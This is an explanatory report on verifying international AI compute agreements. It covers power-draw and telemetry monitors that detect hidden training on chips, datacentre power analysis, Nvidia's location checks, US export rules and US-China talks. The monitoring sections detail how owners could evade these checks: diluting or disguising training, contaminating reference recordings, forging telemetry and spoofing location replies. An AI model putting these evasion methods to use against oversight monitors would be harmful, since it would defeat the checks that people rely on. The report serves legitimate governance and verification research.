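An attestation depends on the chip's maker, and a zero-knowledge proof takes far too much computing to cover everything a data centre does. A sensor on the power cable avoids both problems, can run continuously, and takes its measurements without involving the owner's software. Inspectors could also add it to chips already in use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as open questions whether anyone could identify a chip's work without invading users' privacy, and whether such a method would withstand attempts to fool it. Experiments in 2026 gave the first detailed answers, mostly for single chips.

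### Why training shows up in the current

To train a language model, a chip repeatedly runs text forwards through the model to get predictions, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward phase. The backward phase takes about twice as much computation, so training on a text takes about three times as much as running the model on it. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, leaving the arithmetic circuits idle, so the chip briefly draws less current.

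Inference has its own pattern, in which the chip first reads the whole prompt at once, keeping its arithmetic circuits busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, at a pace that depends mainly on memory speed.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded these patterns with a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a power cable and senses the current's changing magnetic field. Almost all of the signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second. When they cut the recording rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, their method's accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

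The coil's readings may reveal secrets, even though they are just a single fluctuating number and no weights, prompts or training data pass through the coil. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's architecture and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text. An owner might therefore insist that the readings stay on site and that only alarms leave. The parties could also agree on a slow recording rate, which reduces accuracy only slightly, though none of these experiments tested whether it would stop the known attacks.

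### Classifiers that learn from forbidden work

One way to build a monitor is to train a program to distinguish labelled recordings of permitted and forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp trained such a classifier on 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings covered 17 openly available models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it was not trained on.

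They then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. Each time, they trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the other, which mixes a light form of training with a lot of inference. The classifier judges each recording as a whole, and the weight updates took up very little of these recordings. A second test, which checks only for the brief dip that an update causes, raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

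The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that a chip reports about itself once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, so it needs no external sensor. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, used alone or in groups of up to eight, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It mistook other work for training about 3% of the time.

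Rahman and Tajdari also let attackers and defenders take turns. In each of five rounds, the attackers found disguises that often got past the current classifier. The defenders then added those disguises to the examples the classifier learned from, and it then detected all of them. In the last round, the attackers could study the classifier's inner workings. A classifier that had learned from the other disguises detected only 43% of the training hidden by that round's hardest disguise.

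Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defenders have the advantage. That was true in their experiment, where the defenders saw every new disguise, but a cheating state would not supply examples. It could also forge the readings, because its own software reports them, so the method would need chips with tamper-proof reporting. An external coil avoids this kind of forgery, but inspectors have to install and guard it.

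### A check that learns only the declared work

Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that a capable state could fool a classifier with a small loss of speed. They suggested giving inspectors temporary access to the code. While the inspectors confirmed that a chip was doing approved work, they would record its power use. Afterwards they would monitor only its power use and check that it still resembled the recording.

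Kimpson (2026) tested this idea, which he calls a signature check, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip running a model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling. Amodo, the firm building a trial of recomputation, hosted the chip, as it had for Gargiulo and Kulp. The firm is also developing power analysis as one of several verification tools.

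The check works as follows:

1. A program cuts the current recording into five-second windows and reduces each to 25 numbers. These describe the rhythm and frequencies of the current but not its strength.
2. It learns what declared work looks like by repeatedly splitting the declared windows into groups at random values. A window that is unlike the rest ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
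3. A second set of recordings of declared work fixes the alarm threshold, at the level that 5% of its windows exceed.
4. In use, the monitor scores a new, overlapping window every second. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The program had been given no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five types of disguise. Kimpson then ran the monitor on a separate day's recordings, with 188 episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, hidden among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The median leaves out 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on, which Kimpson also counted as detected. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on the same day.

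The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the one alarm came. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but inference lasted less than half an hour, so the true rate could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. The detection results are stronger, though the margin was thin. The windows of the hardest disguise scored at least 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629, and a few windows of declared work scored higher than that. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor or include the diluted training that had fooled both classifiers. The model was less than a twentieth of the size of the smallest that Gargiulo and Kulp used.

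Kimpson also built a classifier from labelled recordings of the same chip. It did nearly as well: it too detected all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the half hour of inference. Classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did much worse on Kimpson's. One missed the hardest disguise completely, and another caught it but also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, but inspectors would face similar differences if they built a classifier in their own laboratory and used it in someone else's data centre.

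An alarm from the signature check means only that the chip's work does not resemble the declared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged a training run that discarded every update, leaving the model unchanged. An agreement that used this check would have to require owners to declare everything their chips do. Inspectors would then need a way to follow up an alarm, such as recomputing the work the owner declared for those minutes.

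*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reverses the method, using a program that learned only what training looks like. The program learned this from models of the Llama family and then recognised the training of Qwen models. This could help confirm that a declared training run took place, but a different kind of language model fell close to the boundary of what the program recognises as training.

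### Loud and silent failure

Inspectors have to record the declared work on the owner's chip, where the owner controls the software. Kimpson altered his own recordings to test what happens when an inspector's are incomplete or contaminated. He distinguishes loud failures, in which the monitor raises alarms on declared work, from silent ones, in which it misses hidden training.

| Recordings of declared work | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work | Failure |
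|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One in 8.8 hours | None |
| Only answer generation, both for learning and for setting the threshold | 164 of 188 episodes began during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Only answer generation for learning; answer generation and idling for the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | None | Silent |
| Complete, with some training mixed into the threshold recordings | Hardest disguise missed entirely | Fewer than before | Silent |

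The third case can arise without dishonesty. Idling looked nothing like the work the program had learned, so it scored high. To keep 95% of the threshold recordings below the alarm level, that level had to be above the idle scores, which also put it above the scores for hidden training.

An owner could cause the same failure on purpose by running training while the inspectors record. Eighteen windows of training, or 90 seconds in about half an hour, were enough to hide the disguised training that was hardest to detect. When training made up 7% of the recordings that the program learns from, the monitor no longer flagged even ordinary full training.

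A monitor that flags nothing may therefore be working correctly or failing to detect training. Inspectors can find out which by running some training themselves and seeing whether the monitor flags it. This test would have immediately exposed the monitor in the third row, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. The monitor in the fourth row would have passed a test that used ordinary training, because it still flagged more than 99% of it while missing disguised training. Inspectors would therefore need test cases that resemble the declared work as closely as well-disguised training does.

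Kimpson concludes that inspectors must supervise the recording and make sure no training can run during it. They should also spread the recording over several days. When he used about four minutes from a single run as the reference, the check flagged 29% of answer generation on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of that run.

Kimpson compares this to authenticating the reference warhead in a template check. But a company's declared work changes far more often than a warhead does, and each new model or software version might require another supervised recording. He did not test how the recording work grows with the number of models a company runs.

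### How much computing a power meter can rule out

Verifying an agreement that limits the size of training runs requires knowing how much computing took place, as well as what kind. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect power meter could rule out if inspectors already knew that the declared work had run. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used limits the total work done. But the energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the most energy-intensive operations the paper measured used 25 times as much energy as the least intensive.

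Suppose the inspectors can confirm the format of the numbers in the declared work. On the A100, an operation in a common format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. If the declared work really used 1.10, the owner could let the inspectors believe that it used 2.19 and spend the difference on hidden work. The energy then allows at most *H* hidden operations, where

*H* = [*D* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + *E*] / *c*.

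- *D* is the number of declared operations.
- *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the lowest and highest energy that each might use.
- *E* is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for everything except computing.
- *c* is the lowest energy that a hidden operation might use, which they measured as 0.51 picojoules.

Even if *E* were zero, each declared operation could hide (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 2.1, others.

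The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip handles some simpler number formats twice as fast. This is a cautious limit, since it assumes that every condition favors the cheat at once. In a trial on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 times its capacity.

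Inspectors could lower the limit to 0.059 if they reran the declared work on their own chips, knew the monitored chip's clock speed, and could assume that the hidden work resembled part of a real language model instead of the arithmetic that uses the least energy. But they cannot yet observe the clock speed, and without it the limit stays at about 1. If the 0.059 limit applied across 100,000 chips, the hidden work could equal the output of 5,900, although Kimpson and colleagues did not extend their calculation beyond one chip. A meter can therefore help account for a data centre's computing, but it cannot replace checks on the declared work itself.

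### False alarms across a fleet

One false alarm in 8.8 hours would be tolerable for a single chip. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have

100,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 270,000

false alarms a day. The estimate is very rough because it rests on one alarm. By the usual statistics for rare events, the true number could be anywhere from about 7,000 to 1.5 million, and chips that are busy may behave differently from the mostly idle one that Kimpson monitored. If inspectors could investigate 100 alarms a day at the site, each chip could afford one about every 1,000 days. That is some 2,700 times less often than in the experiment.

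Inspectors could ignore most isolated alarms, however, because a large training run uses many chips for a long time. If a false alarm lasts ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be showing one at any moment. A forbidden job on 10,000 chips would stand out, and so would a small job that kept setting off alarms on the same few chips for hours. This assumes that false alarms on different chips are independent, but a software update that changed the pattern of the declared work could set off every monitor at once. Nobody has yet run such monitors on a large number of chips.

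### One meter for a whole building

A meter on a building's power supply would raise far fewer alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the amount of electricity a site uses does not show that it runs AI, and that an owner can generate power off the grid. According to them, a site with 10,000 H100 chips has no distinctive power signature from outside. But a meter inside the site that took readings fast enough might detect one in how the demand rises and falls.

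When many chips train one model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, about once a second. Their power use falls by roughly 30% during each exchange. On a single A100, the same cycle changes the power by only about 0.4%. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's power use and searched it for this cycle. The cycle's frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. They instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that measures the strength of each frequency in successive 16-second stretches. It then finds the strongest path of frequencies from one stretch to the next, with a penalty for sudden jumps.

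The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In the simulations, it flagged at least 96% of five-minute recordings of undisguised training and wrongly flagged 1% of recordings without a large training run. Of eight types of disguise, only making the training steps highly irregular often defeated it. The strongest version of this disguise escaped detection in 73% of five-minute recordings. A test that accumulated evidence over a full day still caught 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

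If inspectors ran a new one-day test every day at each of the 86 large sites that Epoch AI had located, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean one false alarm about every 12 days. Real sites would probably produce more, because servers that only read prompts or that process large batches of requests may have a rhythm similar to that of training, as do some of the chips' own power controls. The method also cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a smaller one that the agreement permits. A large enough energy store between the chips and the meter could smooth the rhythm away, so inspectors would then need a second meter between the store and the chips.

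Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training on groups of up to eight linked chips, which is some evidence that disguised training is easier to detect when chips are linked. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many linked chips with an external meter, but they do not yet have the equipment.

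## Chip checks already in use under export controls

Power monitors are still experimental, but simpler checks on AI chips are already in use. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China. In November 2026, the American government and Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, both tightened the checks that enforce the restrictions. The checks are meant to catch smugglers and customers who hide their identity, but verifying a treaty would require some of the same work.

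| Check | Position in early December 2026 | What it is meant to establish | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software | Covers over 100,000 chips; to become compulsory for some foreign cloud firms | Where a chip is and whether it is genuine | The operator, through a service that Nvidia runs; US officials in an audit |
| Nvidia's visits to customers | In use | Whether delivered chips are still on site | Nvidia |
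| Commerce Department rule on remote access | In force since 19 November | Who uses the chips | Data centres and exporters; US officials through licences and reports |
| Chip Security Act | Awaiting final votes in Congress | Where exported chips are | Exporters and the Commerce Department |
| Inspections of the largest buyers | Under consideration in March; no known order | Conditions at the buyer's site | Not settled |

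### How software checks a chip's identity

Fleet Intelligence began in 2025 as a maintenance tool. A small program on each server, called the agent, collects readings such as temperature, power use and faults, and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The operator can use the service to see all its chips, site by site. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, and describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change a server's settings.

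The software can also check whether a chip is genuine, using the kind of signed attestation described earlier for trusted execution environments. A service run by Nvidia compares the chip's signed measurements with the expected values, and the operator's inventory shows whether the chip passed.

The check runs daily or on demand, and should expose non-working replicas like those in the March 2026 indictment. But it works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but cannot attest to them. Because the owner of those chips controls the server, a dishonest owner could presumably run an altered agent that reports chips that are no longer there.

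### How software estimates where a chip is

*Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* cites a company official who said the software measures how long messages take to travel between the chip's server and servers run by Nvidia. The official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the question, the message has gone there and back, so the distance *d* in kilometres is at most

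*d* = 100 × *t*.

Suppose an owner says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, receives its reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 800 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out mainland China. A reply after 40 milliseconds would only put it within 4,000 kilometres, an area that includes both Malaysia and much of China. Owners can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so only a fast reply is good evidence. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so a chip may look further away than it is even when its owner is honest. The verifier therefore needs a server fairly close to every approved site.

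The reply also has to come from the right chip. An owner who had moved a chip to China could leave another computer in Malaysia to reply in its place. This trick fails if the chip's secret key has to sign each timed message, because the message would then have to travel to China and back. Signing also takes time, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance. Nvidia's technical description does not specify whether the chip signs the timed messages, and gives no figures for how accurately the software locates chips.

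### From an optional tool to a condition of business

The location software was optional when it appeared (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, December 2025). It was therefore a poor defence against smugglers, who would not install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They would use the software to show the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, what chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips are where they should be.

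The announcement came a day before a congressional interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether chips had reached China. Huang has said there is no evidence of diversion, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). The Justice Department does allege diversion in the replica server case, but its allegation concerns restricted AI chips in general.

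The 100,000 chips covered so far are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the number of chips covered measures how widely customers have adopted the software, not how well it prevents diversion. Nvidia has not published a false alarm rate, a count of smuggled chips found, or a date for the new requirement. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that the company has disclosed no penalties for ignoring the requirement. The risk of losing favour with Nvidia may be enough to make firms comply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud firms in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

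A smuggled chip would most likely stop reporting. Chips also stop reporting when they break, so someone has to find out why a chip has stopped. At the replacement rate cited earlier, 0.45% a year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year to ordinary failures. An owner could slowly sell off a few hundred and report them as broken, unless inspectors asked to see the broken chips.

Fleet Intelligence does not identify what a chip is computing, but somebody could probably build such a check on top of it, because its readings of power and activity resemble those that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to recognise training. The check would let Nvidia infer more about its customers' work, and a cheating owner could still forge the readings.

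### The rule on remote access

A chip's location does not show who is using it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips rented them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop this. The rule requires an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will provide a large amount of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also covers chips already abroad, so a data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if the site later takes on such a customer. Sites that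 already had such a customer on 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue serving it.

"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and

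12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips.

At full theoretical speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. They would pass the lowest treaty limit discussed earlier, 10²⁴, in 15 days, but would need more than 40 years to reach the highest, 10²⁷.

Chips count together if their data centres work as one pool, so an operator cannot escape the rule by splitting a large cluster between two connected buildings. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without a licence. That would be enough for a lot of small-scale research or for answering users' questions. If the company joined the sites to train one model, the sites would probably count as linked.

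### Checking customers on paper

The rule requires exporters to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether a company from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. An exporter that cannot get this information is presumed to know of a forbidden use until it has resolved the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that these questions extend to the customers' own customers, since a company outside China might rent the chips to train a model for a Chinese one.

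Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to record how much computing they allocate to each group of related customers, and to write audit rights into their contracts. Operators that follow this advice will have records of who used how much computing, which a treaty inspector would also want. But all of this evidence is documentary, so a front company with convincing papers could pass, and the rule's customer checks don't test what the chips do.

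One exception does depend on what the chips are used for. Computing used only to recommend products or content, as in an online shop, needs no licence if the supplier reports the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it made. But the same chip can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within hours. Katten also points out that the rule's introduction, which gives operators of recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence, appears to contradict the rule's text.

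Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. For these exempt shipments, the rule instead requires the exporter to file a report at the start of the following month. The reports will help the Bureau keep a register of chips in the five countries, but they cover only deliveries, not how the chips are used.

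The rule is barely two weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. The penalties could deter an ordinary smuggler. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the maximum civil fine for an export violation is about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. A smuggler who makes a $50 million profit on $100 million of chips would risk a $200 million fine, so by the deterrence condition a 25% chance of detection would be enough to deter them. The calculation changes if the smuggler is beyond the reach of American courts, or if a government values the chips far above their price.

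The checks also add work for honest firms. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said that customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. He said he would still promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped his customers get approval to buy chips.

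The Bureau maintains that its rules have required a licence since 2023 for chips whose main remote user is a Chinese company, and it urges firms that read the rules differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past deals contestable. Any verification system relies on truthful declarations, and operators may hesitate to make them if doing so could mean admitting a violation.

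### Plans for compulsory tracking and inspections

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report diverted chips and disabled trackers, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that would also require the department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

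Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. The act is not yet law, but it probably will be, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In November the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If the 180-day period stays in the bill and the president signs the defence bill around the end of the year, the requirement would be due in mid-2027. Under the original wording, the requirement would not cover chips that never leave the United States, and it would cover chips already abroad only when someone re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country.

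Plans for government inspections are less advanced. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* described a scheme the administration was considering in March 2026. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would go through a simplified process, and larger orders would need approval in advance. Buyers of 200,000 or more would have to invest in American data centres and might have to admit inspectors. The official summary of the November rule includes no such inspections, and the administration does not appear to have ordered them separately. They would have affected very few buyers anyway, since the world's present stock of AI chips equals only about 100 orders of that size.

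### China's objections

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chip tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It told the company to explain the alleged risks and supply evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that adding such controls would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

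Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's server, so it is not a tracker or an off switch inside the chip, as World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* emphasises. Anyone can read the agent's code to confirm what it does. But the code cannot settle China's complaint, which was about the chip itself, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden function. The regulator is not known to have published proof that a shutdown function exists.

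The dispute matters for some of the designs described earlier. Petrie and Aarne's enclosure would permanently disable a chip when someone tampers with it, which is close to what China accused Nvidia of secretly building. The Chinese government objected to that possibility in 2025, so it would presumably want to examine any such mechanism very closely and have a say over who could trigger it.

### A start by one side

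A treaty could build on these checks. Operators are compiling inventories, exporters are recording deliveries and customers, and Nvidia's staff are getting used to visiting sites. When disguises fool the software, engineers will learn what to fix. Nuclear safeguards also began with suppliers who demanded inspection in return for their technology. Rudometkin's willingness to install Nvidia's software suggests that the same bargain can work for chips.

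The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker for China. A state that accepted early nuclear inspections got a reactor or fuel in return, whereas the remote access rule exists largely to deny computing to Chinese companies. The IAEA's board also includes governments whose plants the IAEA inspects, while an American company and an American agency hold the chip records and China can't check anything in exchange. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, where neither the new software requirement nor the licence rule for exports applies.

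Strict enforcement also encourages Chinese companies to use chips from other makers, which have no Nvidia keys and do not appear in Nvidia's inventories. A government that first sees location checks used against its own industry may be harder to persuade that the checks can serve a fair agreement.

The Bureau can amend its rule, for instance by lowering the threshold, without a treaty partner's agreement. This resembles the power to close gaps quickly in Baker's second preparation, but it belongs to one government and can impose nothing on that government's own chips. The power may also need a stronger legal basis, since Nvidia supports legislation that would explicitly authorise the remote access rules. For now, the checks contribute more to developing workable methods, Baker's first preparation, than to an initial verification system. To serve as such a system, they would have to cover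 American data centres too and send their results to a body that both sides accept. Only talks between the United States and China could arrange this.

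## Proposals for a first agreement with known gaps

The United States and China opened official talks on AI in September 2026. Nothing they have announced involves inspections, but researchers have published several designs for a first agreement. The designs differ mainly in how much inspectors should see at the start and who may tighten the rules later.

### What the two governments have agreed

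In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) notes that the letter did not specify how pacing would work.

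Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). At a summit the same month, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to keep exchanging views on risks and benefits (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

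None of this is verification, because neither country has to declare a chip or admit an inspector. If one of them keeps an incident to itself, the other has no agreed way to find out. The presidents also reached an understanding in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. That understanding appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

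Even the dialogue's status is uncertain. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next round would take place on 27 November. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* said the current state of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear.

Trump was blunt about sharing access after the September summit, telling reporters that the United States was leading by at least a year and saying, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He also said the country would not slow down. In November he said that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules (Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*). That leaves some room for an agreement, but not obviously for inspectors.

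In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demanded proof that any rules would also bind American companies, and suggested third-party audits of those companies. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, opposed restricting progress because of any single concern. Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, thinks the most practical starting topics are incident reports, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by non-state groups.

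### Whole-lab inspection

A week after the employees' letter, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argued that the two countries could verify a slowdown now, without any new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could also question employees, examine hardware and have AI systems search the records for violations. The essay calls this whole-lab inspection.

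A major advantage of having inspectors review a company's projects is that they could verify rules that checks on chips cannot. Recomputation may confirm that a declared job ran, but it cannot show why the company ran it. An inspector who reads the project plans could tell whether the job was research into more capable AI. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and check which abilities a company's training data is meant to improve.

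Inside a known company, this would probably catch a lot. A forbidden project leaves traces in messages, logs, budgets and people's memories, and a cheat would have to falsify all of them consistently. But much of the evidence would come from the company's own monitoring systems. A government behind the cheating could have the logs altered and order staff to keep quiet. Inspectors who relied on the company's AI agents to search the records would have the same problem.

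The essay points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads by hand at each other's bases. But covers hid the design of those warheads, and reading a laboratory's code is more like inspecting a warhead without its cover, because it can reveal the design.

Inspectors would also need to know that no large project existed outside the companies they visited. For this, the essay relies mainly on auditing chip suppliers. That should work well for chips not yet made, if Taiwan and other producing countries cooperate. It would work much less well for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million of those to stay unaccounted for. Whole-lab inspection would be most likely to miss a secret state laboratory using old chips.

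### Whether the secrets are already gone

The AI Frontiers essay predicts that the two countries will tolerate this exposure because each can already steal most of the other's AI secrets. Employees spread secrets when they change jobs, publish research or post breakthroughs on internal chat. Spies can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware. All of this is plausible, but the essay does not estimate how much anyone has stolen.

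Some evidence, however, suggests that Chinese companies did not already have the weights of American models. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless. If it is true, the companies were copying American models by asking them questions, which they would have had much less reason to do if they already had the weights.

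Even if many secrets have already leaked, inspection can also add to what a rival knows. An inspector with a laboratory's complete records could learn which of hundreds of ideas had worked and which had wasted a year, while a thief gets only fragments and cannot be sure they are current. The leading country would lose more from this, which is the point of Trump's remark. If the agreement then collapsed, the trailing country would resume the race from a better position.

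### Whether states would wait for private methods

Governments have let inspectors into missile bases and enrichment plants with nothing more advanced than covers, escorts and cameras, although those procedures did keep the most valuable secrets hidden. Critics of a slowdown, as AI Frontiers describes them, hold that states will refuse verification until it can protect their secrets, and that the technology for this is not yet robust. The earlier inspections show that this is too strong as a general claim about states.

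AI Frontiers predicts that a shock, such as mass unemployment or terrorists building a weapon with AI, will change what governments accept. This is possible, since Soviet leaders came to care less about secrecy in the 1980s. Whole-lab inspection therefore makes sense as an emergency plan that governments could prepare now and use if their priorities suddenly changed.

The two camps are partly talking about different rules. Harack and colleagues find that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would require major investment in new equipment. Inspectors can count chips while learning fairly little about what a laboratory is doing, but to enforce limits on research they would need to know almost everything about it. A first agreement can therefore begin with rules that inspectors can check without seeing much sensitive information, while engineers develop ways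 to verify the other rules that protect secrets.

Those methods have drawn interest in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. So far this is practical only for a sample of a data centre's work.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

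The War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative*, by Mark Daley of Western University in Canada, doubts that better technology alone will settle the matter. Daley describes a loop:

1. The verifier asks for data about chips, connections and network traffic. The same data could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, and which sites work for its security services.
2. The prover fears this and restricts the data.
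3. With less data, the verifier has more doubt about compliance.
4. Opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
5. The higher standard requires more access, which takes both sides back to the first step.

Improvements in AI speed up the loop. Better analysis finds more violations in the same data, but it also extracts more secrets from them, so the prover restricts the data further.

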